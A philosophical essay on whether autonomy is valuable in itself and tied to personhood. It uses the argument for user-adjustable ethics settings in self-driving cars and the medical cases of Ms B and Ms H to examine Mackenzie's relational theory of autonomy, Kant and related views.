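# Autonomy as a moral value: does restricting people's decisions about their own lives harm them as persons?

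## The argument for letting users decide

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greeks used the word for self-governing city-states, and philosophers did not widely treat autonomy as a property of persons until the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant grounded human dignity in autonomy. John Stuart Mill never used the word in *On Liberty*, but most readers take him to be defending self-determination there. In present-day ethics, autonomy comes up in disputes over people's say in their own lives, including those about consent to medical treatment, euthanasia, abortion and advertising. More recently, some philosophers have argued from what autonomy is and why it matters that the person using a self-driving car should decide what the car protects when it cannot protect everything.

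A case from San Francisco illustrates the kind of decision at stake. In January 2026 Doug Fulop was riding home at night with two other passengers in a Waymo, a driverless taxi. A man crossed in front of the car, doubled back, punched its windows, tried to lift it, and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The passengers wanted to get away, but a Waymo stops when a person is nearby, and its software does not let a rider climb into the driver's seat and take over. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, they called the police and then Waymo's support line, whose staff said that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone stood next to it and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which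 distracted him. He moved off a little, and the car drove away.

Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence". A similar report followed in May. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* describes how remote support declined a passenger's request to move the car while two men smashed its windows. In both cases the company had decided beforehand, for every rider, whether a car should edge away from an attacker and risk hurting him, or stay still and risk harm to the people inside.

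### The argument in premises

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, argue that riders should have a say in such matters. Their argument concerns what manufacturers should build into cars that do most or all of their own navigating, as Waymo's did on 15 million trips in 2025.

The argument starts from the fact that some things will go wrong on the road, however good the hardware and software. These failures include delays and exhaust fumes as well as deaths. In the hardest example, a car can swerve left and perhaps fall off a bridge, swerve right into cyclists, or go straight on into pedestrians who have stepped out without looking. Every option is bad, so something has to determine what the car protects and what it sacrifices. Without further instructions, the car's learned driving algorithms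 will determine this, and the result may look random to an observer. An *ethics setting* is an instruction, fixed in advance, about which values the machine should protect when they conflict. Examples are "protect the passengers", "choose the route with the lowest emissions" and "slow down to let other cars merge". A manufacturer could fix the settings for everybody, or users could choose their own, ideally afresh for each trip.

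Soltanzadeh and colleagues first give a practical reason for having ethics settings at all, which is that settings let human beings, rather than opaque algorithms, decide what to save when something fails. That reason works equally well for settings the manufacturer fixes. (So, by itself, it gives Fulop nothing. Waymo's rule was a human decision too.) They also argue that settings make it clearer who is responsible for an outcome. The reason for putting the *user* in charge that concerns autonomy is a separate one, and they get through it in little more than a paragraph. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

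1. Autonomy is "the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's life".
2. Philosophers use autonomy to define what a person is and to justify the value they give to a person's life.
3. Because it plays that role, autonomy is valuable in itself.
4. Autonomy depends on freedom to act, so taking away someone's choices about their own life and identity restricts their autonomy.
5. How a vehicle handles a failure is, for its user, one of those choices.
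6. Settings that users can adjust let them make that choice.
7. Others ought to respect a person's autonomy.
8. Therefore adjustable settings support and respect users' autonomy, and are valuable for that reason, however users adjust them.

On this argument, if one rider tells her car to put its passengers first and another tells his to spare pedestrians no matter what, both cars embody the same value, because the value lies in the riders making the decision, whatever they decide. The same is true when one person picks the low-emission route on Monday and the fastest one on Tuesday.

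In a footnote, the authors go further and say that manufacturers and regulators have an obligation to let users control the outcome of "all morally significant decisions". But they would let regulators forbid settings that discriminate between other road users by race or gender, because the duty to protect others from harm, or at least not to make harming them easier, outweighs the duty to the user. They do not discuss a case like Fulop's, where the setting a frightened rider would want might injure the man he fears.

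### Definitions, moral claims and facts

These eight lines are not all the same sort of statement, and one tests them in different ways.

Premise 1, that autonomy is an authority, is a definition taken from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, who has a worked-out account of where such authority comes from. No experiment can refute a definition, though it can be more or less useful and may not fit the rest of an argument. Premise 4, which links autonomy to freedom to act, is also mostly a matter of what the words mean, because it defines what counts as restricting autonomy. Whether anyone has taken a choice away from a given rider is a factual question, and in Fulop's case an easy one.

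Premise 2 is a factual claim about whether people who write about personhood define it through autonomy, so we can check it by reading their work. Premise 6 is also factual, but it depends on engineering. A menu option to "protect the passengers" gives the user the decision only if the car can recognise the relevant situations and carry out the instruction.

The argument's moral force comes from the claims that autonomy is valuable in itself (premise 3) and that others ought to respect it (premise 7). Something is valuable in itself, or *intrinsically*, if it is worth having apart from anything it brings about. Soltanzadeh and colleagues present autonomy's intrinsic value as following from its role in defining personhood, saying that it is valuable "as" philosophers use it to define what a person is. But the claim that philosophers use a concept in a certain way is different from the claim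 that the thing is valuable, so the two are numbered separately above. They describe respect for autonomy as a *deontological* principle, meaning one that concerns what people must do or not do to each other, whatever the overall balance of good results. The practical case for ethics settings, by contrast, depends entirely on results.

The authors never explicitly state the remaining premise, premise 5. They say that people exercise autonomy by making decisions that affect their lives, and they treat decisions about how to manage a vehicle's failures as decisions of that kind. The premise is partly factual, because it depends on whether and how much the setting affects the user's life. It is also partly moral, because a decision about who gets hit in a crash affects other people's lives at least as much as the user's.

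### Four senses of autonomy

The argument draws on more than one meaning of "autonomy." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sets out four meanings that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished.

- Autonomy as a **capacity** is the ability to govern oneself. Fulop had it all through the attack: he could weigh the danger, rule out running for it, and call for help.
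- Autonomy as a **condition** is actually governing oneself. For six minutes, as far as his own movements went, Fulop did not.
- Autonomy as an **ideal** is a goal to aim at, the life of someone fully authentic and free of manipulation. Perhaps nobody reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this ideal with a "basic" autonomy which any plausible theory has to grant to most adults.
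- Autonomy as a **right** is sovereignty over oneself, a claim that others keep out of one's decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers often ascribe this right to people because of their dignity or their potential for self-government, and not because they have developed the capacity to any particular degree.

In premise 1, "authority" sounds most like autonomy as a right. When philosophers connect autonomy with the dignity of persons, as in premise 2, they often mean the capacity. What Fulop lost in the stopped car looks like the condition. These differences don't show that the argument fails, since the right might rest on the capacity and protect the condition, but a reader has to keep asking which sense is meant.

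Kant used the word in another sense, in which *moral autonomy* is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy extends to any part of life, including parts that raise no moral questions, and most philosophers think a person can have plenty of it and still behave badly. Ethics settings deal with moral questions, but they are supposed to respect personal autonomy. A user who selfishly tells the car to save its passengers, no matter who else is harmed, is still exercising personal autonomy.

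A self-driving car is not autonomous in any of Feinberg's senses. When engineers call a vehicle autonomous, they mean that it can do most or all of the navigating without input from its user. It need not have motives or reasons to do that, and it has no life of its own to govern. Soltanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that current machines are neither conscious nor autonomous in the rich philosophical sense, but they do not pursue the point because their subject is the autonomy of users. The shared word is unfortunate, because passengers may get to decide less as the car becomes more "autonomous".

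### Freedom, harm and paternalism

Freedom, as the word is most commonly used, is the absence of constraints on choosing and acting, though some philosophers add that a free person must also have the resources and power to get things done. Autonomy depends on whether the desires and values behind a choice are the person's own. A person can have one without the other. An addicted smoker who has money and a shop next door is free to buy cigarettes, but he may not be autonomous about smoking if he wishes he did not want them. A prisoner with settled convictions of her own has very little freedom, but on some accounts she is still autonomous.

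Some philosophers think autonomy requires outside conditions, such as a reasonable range of options and some social freedom. Others hold that the right inner capacities are enough, even when circumstances prevent a person from acting on them. Soltanzadeh and colleagues are closer to the first view, since their premise is that autonomy "is conditioned by freedom to act". If inner capacities were enough, it would be hard to see how a locked steering wheel could affect a rider's autonomy.

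An act *harms* someone if it makes them worse off, and *wrongs* them if it violates what others owe them. Often one act does both, but not always. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, learns nothing of use and never mentions it has wronged the friend, arguably without making her life go any worse. A baker who loses his customers to a better baker is harmed, but nobody has wronged him.

The difference matters for the stopped cars, because not every passenger resented the experience. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a speaker and writer on technology, told the reporters that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after around five minutes. He said he had felt safe and thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. If he is right, he was not harmed by the car staying still and may well have benefited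 from it. But his being content does not settle whether a company owes its passengers a say in the matter.

*Paternalism* is restricting or overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, such as those of a passenger too drunk to know what he is asking for. Hard paternalism interferes with voluntary choices too. Hardly anyone objects when parents are paternalistic towards small children, because small children lack the autonomy that counts against treating adults this way.

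Many restrictions are not paternalistic. Waymo's rule about not moving near people presumably exists to protect the people outside the car, so it overrode what Fulop wanted, but not for his sake. Keeping riders out of the driver's seat is harder to classify, since a panicking rider at the wheel endangers himself and everyone around him. Compulsory seat belts are hard to classify for the same reason. A seat belt mostly protects its wearer, which is why philosophers tend to use seat-belt laws as a textbook case of paternalism, but Soltanzadeh and colleagues offer them as an example of a minor restriction that protects others.

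### Compromised autonomy and harmed personhood

The 2020 argument describes the autonomy of a person who loses a decision of this kind as "compromised" in one place and "restricted" in another. It does not describe the loss as harming anyone's personhood, or as harming anyone *as a person*.

The premises listed above don't establish that stronger claim. They would need an additional premise, something like the claim that whatever restricts a person's exercise of autonomy on some occasion also damages the status that autonomy supports. It is easy to overlook this gap because Premise 2 includes autonomy in the definition of a person, so restricting my autonomy can seem to diminish what makes me a person.

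The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the basic respect people owe to every person from the special respect they may owe to particular choices. Its example is someone who has been brainwashed. Many would say that others still must not harm or lie to him, but that they need not go along with his demands. So it at least makes sense to say that a restriction can fail to respect a person's choice without diminishing their personhood.

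"Harming someone's personhood" is also ambiguous. It might mean that she loses some of her status as a person, so that she has weaker moral claims on other people than before. Or it might mean that others treat her as though she had less of that status, which is closer to a wrong than a harm and could happen even if her status never changed.

Fulop put his own complaint in neither form. The Star quotes him as saying that passengers "deserve more safety than that", and he said he would avoid the service at night unless Waymo changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens its riders. "Deserve" suggests that he thought the company had wronged him. But he was asking the company to step in and get him out of there, and a car could do that without giving its rider any settings to choose.

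## What it means to have authority over one's own decisions

The first premise of the argument about ethics settings is that autonomy is the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's life. It comes from a 2008 article by Catriona Mackenzie, which appeared in Spanish translation as Mackenzie (2019), *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*. The article discusses hospital patients rather than cars, mainly patients whose doctors have some reason to doubt that a decision is really the patient's own.

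She means *normative authority*, the standing to settle a question so that other people have reason to accept your answer because it is yours. An expert's authority is different. If a neurologist tells a patient that she will not walk again, the patient has reason to believe it because the neurologist is probably right. If the patient then refuses another operation, the surgeon has reason not to operate, even if he thinks she is wrong.

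Mackenzie describes authority over one's own decisions as something autonomy is presumed to confer, not as autonomy itself. She writes that the duty to respect people's autonomy rests on that presumption. On this view, autonomous people get to make the decisions that matter in their own lives for their own reasons, whatever those are, even if they sometimes decide unwisely.

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja turned this into a definition. But if autonomy and authority are the same thing, autonomy cannot explain authority, and the definition does not help us work out who has either. In Mackenzie's wording, autonomy is a way of governing one's life, and authority is a standing that comes with it. To know whether a decision has authority, we must therefore first know whether the person made it autonomously. Most adults are presumed to have done so, and the presumption would normally cover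 a rider choosing a car's settings. But evidence can defeat the presumption, and then somebody has to judge, using some test, whether the person was autonomous.

### Ms B and Ms H

Mackenzie discusses two patients. One, Ms B, was 43 and had run a hospital's social work department. A malformation of the blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator, and surgery restored only a little movement in her neck. She asked the hospital to switch the ventilator off, in line with a living will she had made eighteen months earlier.

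Three psychiatrists assessed Ms B within two weeks, and each found her competent to decide. Then one withdrew the finding, and a second did the same. The ventilator stayed on, and she was given antidepressants. Two months later the first psychiatrist reassessed her and found her competent. She turned down a "weaning" programme, which would have tested whether she could gradually depend less on the machine, because she expected it to end in a slow and painful death that would rob her of her dignity and distress her family. She kept asking for the ventilator to be removed, and eventually sued the hospital for trespass.

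In the England and Wales High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss found Ms B competent and ruled for her. She rejected specialists' argument that Ms B did not know enough to refuse weaning because she had never tried it. She thought that Ms B and some of the staff had different values, and that the staff had failed to see the matter from Ms B's side. According to a case summary, she held that a severely disabled patient who is mentally competent has the same right to personal autonomy as anyone else with mental capacity.

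Mackenzie based Ms H on a real patient described to her by a doctor who doubted that respect for autonomy is much help in difficult cases. Ms H has an aggressive bone cancer. Surgeons have amputated her leg below the knee, and chemotherapy has made her hair fall out. Her doctors think her chances of surviving in the short to medium term are quite good. But her husband has left her because he is ashamed of her and thinks her disability would be too great a burden. Ms H has always understood herself through her community's traditional ideas of what a woman is for. She now feels worthless and tells the medical team that she wants to die and will refuse further treatment if the cancer spreads.

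Most readers will feel that Ms B's request settles the matter, but they will be less sure that Ms H's does. A theory of authority should explain this difference in reaction or show that it is mistaken.

### Does authority come from our ignorance of other minds?

One approach would not require the doctors to judge anyone's autonomy. Butler-Sloss cited the philosopher Kim Atkins, who grounds respect for autonomy in *epistemic humility*, the recognition that we know little about other people. On this view, no one else can experience Ms B's life from her position, so others should normally not judge what would make it good for her. As Mackenzie reports the view, carers must also try to imagine the patient's situation, and giving her more facts to face is not enough.

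This fits Ms B's complaint well. She told the court she felt that the hospital had treated her as unreasonable for putting people in an awkward position and was pressing her to go along with weaning quietly and conveniently, whatever the harm to her and her family.

But the doctors are just as unable to experience from the inside the life of Ms H or of a patient with a delusion. If the doctors' ignorance were enough to give a patient authority, all three patients would have equal authority. Mackenzie distinguishes between recognising someone's humanity and respecting her autonomy. A doctor can take Ms H's point of view seriously, and try hard to understand it, while still thinking that illness, trauma or years of subordination have limited her authority over her own decisions.

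A person's point of view can also be divided. Ms B apparently once told her doctors that she was relieved the ventilator was still on, and she agreed to consider a spinal rehabilitation programme. The hospital put great weight on this. Ms B replied that she had never changed her mind. She said she had agreed to consider rehabilitation because the finding of incompetence had ruled out what she really wanted, and that she was relieved not to have to say goodbye to her friends and family just yet. Her explanation is convincing, but the hospital could not have worked out which of her remarks had authority just from the fact that her experience was hers alone.

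Humility gives doctors a good reason to listen to a patient and to be slow to overrule her, but it doesn't explain why her decision should count once they have listened and still think she is wrong. Mackenzie does not press this further difficulty. If we defer to Ms B because she knows more about herself than we do, our reason to defer weakens as we learn more about her. Yet a husband of forty years may know very well what his wife would enjoy, what would make her miserable and when she is fooling herself, and that knowledge gives him no right to decide for her.

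### Competence

If authority depends on autonomy, the doctors need some account of what makes a decision autonomous. The least demanding accounts require competence and little else. In medical ethics that usually means that the patient can understand the relevant information, judge it in the light of her values and tell her carers what she has decided. (Courts have their own tests, which may be stricter for very grave decisions.)

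The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two "minimalist" views of autonomy. Uma Narayan considers a choice autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. Sarah Buss holds that people govern themselves unless an affliction such as intense pain, anxiety or depression badly distorts their reasoning.

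Ms B passes easily, and so does Ms H, unless she is clinically depressed or something similar. Nothing in the case suggests that she misunderstands her illness, and her husband's influence on her outlook through his contempt isn't by itself an impairment. Narayan would probably count this result as a strength of her view, since she wants to leave the state few excuses for interfering in people's lives. She had in mind women such as the Sufi Pirzadi of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil themselves in public. They know well that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the propriety and standing it gives them, and Narayan objects to dismissing them as dupes.

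### Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman on making a desire one's own

Most philosophers who write about autonomy think it requires *authenticity* as well as competence. Authenticity is the condition a desire or value must meet to be the person's own.

Harry Frankfurt's influential proposal relies on the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addicted smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. He has the craving but does not identify with it. A contented smoker has the same craving and is happy to have it. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is one's own, roughly, if one identifies with it wholeheartedly. His classic essay was about freedom, and he only later extended the idea to autonomy, as Knutzen (2020) points out in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*.

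Gerald Dworkin similarly defines autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. He adds that this reflection must be free of influences such as coercion and manipulation, a condition he calls *procedural independence*. Theories of this kind are *procedural* because they specify how a person must arrive at a choice but leave open what she chooses.

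Ms B reflected a great deal on her decision. She was a Christian, and she told the court how hard she had found it to square the decision with her faith. Her reflection counts in her favour on Dworkin's account, but her conflicting commitments might count against her on a strict reading of Frankfurt's. Ms H does not reflect much on who she is, but as far as we know she accepts the traditional picture of a wife without reservation. It would be odd if that gave her a stronger claim than Ms B to authority over her own decisions.

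The philosopher Thomas Hill described a more extreme character, the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career, and tends not to form interests of her own. She is not ambivalent about this. By Frankfurt's test, her wish to defer seems to be entirely her own, but many feminist philosophers find that hard to believe. If other people's treatment of someone can shape her first-order desires, it can also shape the higher-order desires that are supposed to show that the first-order ones are her own.

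John Christman tries to settle whether a desire is a person's own by looking at where it came from. On his theory, a value is her own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to hold it. She need not be enthusiastic about it or have actually done the reflecting. But her capacity to reflect must be undistorted, and Christman lists overwhelming emotion, drugs, intimidation, depression and a lack of education among the things that can distort it.

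Mackenzie doubts that the alienation test does much to show that Ms H's decision is not autonomous. If someone explained to Ms H how her upbringing and marriage had formed her, she might well shrug and say that this is how women are raised. Christman could still deny that her decision is autonomous, because depression or her husband's bullying might have damaged her ability to reflect. That seems to give the answer Mackenzie wants, but it depends entirely on facts about Ms H's history and state of mind that the case leaves open. If she turned out not to have been depressed or bullied, Christman would have to accept her decision as autonomous.

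Knutzen objects more generally that procedural theories don't explain why autonomy gives other people reasons. Even if Ms H's desires are in complete agreement with one another and she accepts how she came to have them, it isn't obvious why that should oblige an oncologist not to interfere. Knutzen favours theories that also require a capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. Under such a theory, Ms H's authority would depend on whether she can see what she still has to live for. The drawback is that someone else then has to say what the genuine reasons are, and Ms B's doctors thought they knew hers.

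### Oshana on social independence

Marina Oshana thinks these theories are mistaken about what autonomy consists in. She treats it as a condition of a whole life, in which a person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that give it direction. On her view, someone under another person's control is not autonomous, however carefully she has thought about her situation and however sincerely she accepts it. Oshana's best-known example is a woman who once practised medicine and lived independently, and who now chooses a life of complete obedience to her husband and religious leaders under the Taliban. Oshana holds that this woman's life is not autonomous, even though her choice of it may have been.

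This makes Oshana's theory *relational* in the strong sense that certain social relations are part of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such theories from those on which social relations only cause autonomy to develop or decline. Almost everyone accepts the causal claim, since people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends.

Oshana's theory easily explains the case of Ms H, who as a subordinate wife lacked the independence that autonomy requires. Her husband has now left, so she may be more independent, though it can hardly feel that way to her. Ms B's case is harder to explain. While she was on the ventilator against her will, the hospital had the power to keep her there, and she depended on its staff for her most basic bodily functions. By Oshana's definition, she lacked autonomy during the months when she was demanding respect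 for it. If authority came from autonomy in this sense, the hospital could have taken away Ms B's authority just by ignoring it.

I think most people would agree that holding authority is different from getting one's way. A court has still issued an order even if no one enforces it. Oshana's conditions describe something valuable that Ms B had lost, but they cannot have given her the standing to complain of losing it.

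### Mackenzie on seeing oneself as the source

Mackenzie's 2008 theory falls between Christman's and Oshana's. She agrees that authority starts from a person's *practical identity*, meaning her sense of who she is and what she cares about. But she argues that besides making decisions that express this identity, the person must regard herself as a legitimate source of authority, able and entitled to speak for herself.

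Following Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, she breaks this down into three attitudes people have towards themselves. *Self-respect* is seeing oneself as the moral equal of others, with the same claim to be heard. *Self-trust* is confidence in one's own convictions, feelings and judgments, and *self-esteem* is a sense that one's life and commitments are worthwhile.

Ms B had all of these. She sued a hospital because it would not take her view seriously, and she trusted her judgment through a long struggle with her conscience. Mackenzie thinks that even her wish to die came from self-esteem, because she believed her life ought to be meaningful and was convinced that in her condition it no longer could be. Mackenzie adds that other people with the same condition may see their lives quite differently. Ms H doesn't think of herself as anyone's equal. She cannot picture any future except the one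 she had expected, and she sees no value in her life apart from her marriage. So her request, for the reasons she gives and at this point in her treatment, lacks the authority that Ms B's had.

Mackenzie starts from the idea that autonomous people may decide for their own reasons, *whatever they are*, but her verdict on Ms H relies heavily on what Ms H's reasons are. Mackenzie can answer that she is not ruling out any particular decision. If Ms H had said, with Ms B's confidence, that she had been through enough chemotherapy and wanted no more, the same refusal would have had authority. Philosophers call such a theory *weakly substantive* because it builds in some values, here ones such as self-respect, without telling people what to choose. Still, the doctors can discover that Ms H lacks self-respect only by listening to her reasons and finding something wrong with them, so in practice it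 may be difficult to tell "she doesn't value herself" from "she doesn't value what she should".

People develop and maintain these attitudes in relationships with others who recognise them as equals, which is why Mackenzie calls her theory relational too. Ms H's husband never recognised her as an equal. Ms B had plenty of self-respect, but she needed a court to confirm her authority before anyone would act on it.

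Andrea Westlund describes this second kind of dependence in *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*. She accepts that autonomy, in one sense, involves sovereign authority over one's choices, but argues that people must be able to share this authority with each other. They share it through *normative powers*, which are abilities to change what people may or must do by communicating a decision, as when someone promises or consents. These powers work only if others recognise the speaker as entitled to use them. Ms B's case seems a clear example of what happens without this recognition. She refused the ventilator, and for months the hospital treated her refusal as evidence about her state of mind when it should have ended the matter.

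Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) also offers a less demanding alternative to Mackenzie's list of attitudes. It argues that autonomy depends on being disposed to hold oneself answerable to other people's critical questions about the commitments one acts on. This condition is relational because it involves a real or imagined questioner, but it doesn't require any particular values. Ms B answered for her decision at length and in public. Whether Ms H's decision is autonomous would depend on how she reacted if a nurse gently asked her why her husband's opinion should decide what her life is worth. She might have an answer, but if she could not see that the question called for one, Westlund's test would count against her.

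### Three dimensions of autonomy

By 2014 Mackenzie had come to think that these theories were partly talking past each other. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper (2014), *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, she argues that autonomy has three dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-determination** is having the freedom and the opportunities to make important choices about one's life and carry them out.
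- **Self-governance** is having the skills to make choices that fit one's practical identity, where that identity is one's own. Competence and authenticity belong here.
- **Self-authorization** is regarding oneself as having the authority to do both. It involves being ready to answer to others for one's reasons, having the right attitudes towards oneself, and being recognised by others as autonomous.

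In her earlier work, Mackenzie treated self-authorization as necessary for self-governance. "I now think this is a mistake," she writes. She thinks Oshana made a similar mistake by including social freedom in the definition of self-governance, because many people who live under severe constraints clearly still govern themselves.

The division makes Ms B's case much easier to describe. On the ventilator she was self-governing and regarded herself as having authority, though the hospital's refusal to recognise that authority was a failure in the third dimension. She chiefly lacked self-determination in the matter she cared about most. Doug Fulop was in a similar position for six minutes, stuck in a Waymo while a man attacked it. Ms H's case is nearly the reverse, because her trouble would remain even if her doctors did as she asked and she had all the self-determination she wanted.

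The premise that Soltanzadeh and colleagues borrow, that autonomy needs freedom to act, is about self-determination, and so is the offer of a menu of settings. The link between autonomy and personhood draws more on self-governance, so anyone who argues from self-determination to self-governance needs to explain how they are connected. Mackenzie thinks the connections are causal, since people with few options may stop being able to imagine others, and people whom nobody takes seriously may lose confidence in their own judgment. But these effects take a pattern of treatment, and one blocked choice would seldom be enough to cause them.

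Autonomy depends on opportunities as well as the absence of interference. Stoljar, discussing Joseph Raz's theory, gives the example of well-educated women whose only feasible plans of life are to become a nun or a wife. Their autonomy suffers even if nobody gives them orders.

Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, counts seven conditions across Mackenzie's three dimensions of autonomy and thinks an eighth is missing, namely that the particular decision must cohere with the person's practical identity. This seems right if the theory is meant to guide doctors, because they need to know about the particular request and Mackenzie's conditions mostly describe the patient. A patient could be free, skilled and self-respecting and still, after a dreadful night, ask for something very out of character.

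### Christman's objection

The more demanding a theory's conditions for autonomy are, the more people will fail to meet them. Christman argues that calling someone non-autonomous denies her the status of an independent citizen whose outlook counts when a democracy makes its policies. Theories with demanding social conditions would deny this status to people who sincerely accept a traditional or religious way of life, and to many who are already marginalised. They would also give others an excuse to interfere with these people for their own good. Christman's underlying worry is about *perfectionism*, here the view that a value can be valid for a person whether or not she accepts it.

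Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, raises a related objection to any theory that makes social relations part of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as the feature of persons that ought to prevent paternalism. Holroyd argues that a relational theory of this kind cannot identify who should be protected from hard paternalism, which overrides even voluntary choices. If a woman's subordination makes her non-autonomous, and non-autonomous people lose their protection, then her husband's domination of her becomes a reason for officials to overrule her as well.

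Mackenzie accepts that the danger is real but thinks every theory with any substance faces it. Ms H would probably fail Christman's own competence conditions, so he too has to say what her doctors should do, but he gives them no guidance. Mackenzie also points out that autonomy varies by degree and by area of life. A woman may be a confident, effective professor yet be content to let her husband handle all the money. Mackenzie would set a very low threshold for the rights of a citizen, including freedom from paternalistic interference by the state, so that nobody would lose those rights by failing a more demanding test of personal autonomy. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she adds that people's standing as moral equals and as sources of valid claims does not vary by degree.

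She largely concedes the charge of perfectionism. She believes that autonomy is part of a good human life, at least in modern liberal democracies, and that a just society should promote it. But it can do this without forcing anyone, for example by funding education or reforming institutions that keep people subordinate.

Mackenzie applies the same thought to Ms H. Respect for a patient whose autonomy is impaired includes a duty to *promote* it. Ms H's doctors should first treat her as someone to whom things matter, which hospitals do not always do. They should then try to understand how her situation looks to her, and try to change how she sees herself, with the help of relatives, friends or a cancer support group. She is apparently a talented seamstress, and might come to value that again, or find a role as a grandmother or a friend. Mackenzie expects the process to be slow, and she warns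 that the doctors' encouragement can easily feel like pressure because they have so much more power and status than a patient like Ms H.

This is a much better answer than either immediately doing what Ms H asks or declaring her incompetent. It also suits the case, because Ms H is refusing treatment that she will need only if the cancer spreads, and until then her doctors can talk to her without overriding her refusal. But the 2008 article does not say what they should do if it spreads and she still refuses for the same reasons. In 2014 Mackenzie allows that when patients fall short of the required threshold even with support, a legal guardian or the family may sometimes be the right people to decide. If that covers Ms H, Christman was right that the conditions can lead to someone else making the decision. If it doesn't, her refusal must stand for some reason other than the authority that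 Ms B's had and hers lacks.

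## How autonomy is tied to being a person

Mackenzie thinks Ms H's autonomy is impaired but her standing as a moral equal is not. If so, being a person cannot just be a matter of how autonomous someone is. Yet according to premise 2 of the argument for user control, philosophers define persons through autonomy. Soltanzadeh and colleagues support this premise only by citing two references.

"Person" here refers to a moral status, not a biological kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls it *full moral status*. At its core is a very strong presumption against killing the person, experimenting on her or directly making her suffer, even to save several other people. Some philosophers add that others have strong reasons to help her and to treat her fairly. No status is higher, so all persons are equal in this respect. Most non-philosophers think that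 infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities also have full moral status.

### Necessary, sufficient or most valued

Saying that autonomy defines a person might mean that autonomy is *necessary*, so that nobody is a person without it. Defenders of this view must show that every being without autonomy also lacks a person's moral claims, and one convincing counterexample would refute it. It might also mean that autonomy is *sufficient*, so that anything autonomous is a person, including an intelligent Martian. This requires an argument that autonomy is important enough to generate those moral claims by itself, but leaves open whether other things can generate them too. A strict definition would assert that autonomy is both necessary and sufficient.

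Someone could also hold that governing their own lives is the most valuable thing persons do. This differs from claiming that it makes them persons. Raising children may be the most valuable thing many people ever do, but nobody thinks it is what makes them persons. Defending the claim about value requires comparing autonomy with love, knowledge, pleasure and other goods, and giving a reason to rank it first. James Griffin, who thinks human rights protect our ability to choose and pursue our own idea of a good life, relies on a claim close to this one.

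If autonomy is sufficient for personhood, that would establish that adult riders are persons. But it would not tell us what they lose when they lose some autonomy, because they might still be persons on other grounds. If autonomy is supposed to be precious because personhood depends on it, it must also be necessary for personhood.

### Kant on rational nature

Kant comes closest to asserting both. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that rational nature is an end in itself. The things we want are valuable because we want them, but rational beings have a worth, which he called dignity, that does not depend on anyone's wanting them. He concluded that we must never treat the humanity in ourselves or others merely as a means. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it treats the lender this way, because the lender could not agree to the loan if he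 knew the promise was false. On Kant's view, autonomy is the source of dignity, and beings without autonomy may be used as mere means.

By autonomy, Kant means moral autonomy, in which the will gives itself the moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches his reasoning roughly as follows. When we use reasons to choose what to do, we have to think of ourselves as free, which means that nothing external to the will determines what we do. But a free will does not act at random, so it needs a law. If that law came from outside the will, the will would not be free, so the will must give the law to itself. The law can't take its content from anyone's desires or circumstances, because those are contingent. All that remains is the requirement that it be universal. We must therefore act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. The capacity to do this doesn't depend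 on anything peculiar to me, so I owe other people the same respect for it that I owe myself.

This explains why persons are equals, but it also makes Kant's autonomy a poor basis for a person's authority over her own career and medical treatment. A woman who becomes a nurse because she likes the work bases her choice on her tastes and circumstances, which Kant excluded from the moral law. Her choice is permissible, but her dignity does not come from it. Kant used suicide to escape suffering as an example of treating one's *own* humanity merely as a means. It is debatable whether Ms B was doing that when she asked the hospital to switch off her ventilator, but Kant did not think that a person's dignity entitles her to decide whether to go on living.

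Kant can also be read more broadly. The entry on moral status describes Kantian autonomy as the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, which includes deciding to become a nurse. Kant also thought that we have a duty to help others with their permissible ends, so a Kantian has some grounds to defend the nurse if her family try to stop her. But the Kantian still has to explain why setting any end, however trivial, should have the dignity that Kant gave to moral lawgiving.

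### Korsgaard on practical identity

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. On her view, they answer by appealing to a practical identity, such as being a nurse, a Muslim or somebody's friend. If a manager tells a nurse to falsify a patient's chart, she may feel that she couldn't do it and still be a nurse. She imposes the obligation to refuse on herself, because it depends on an identity she endorses.

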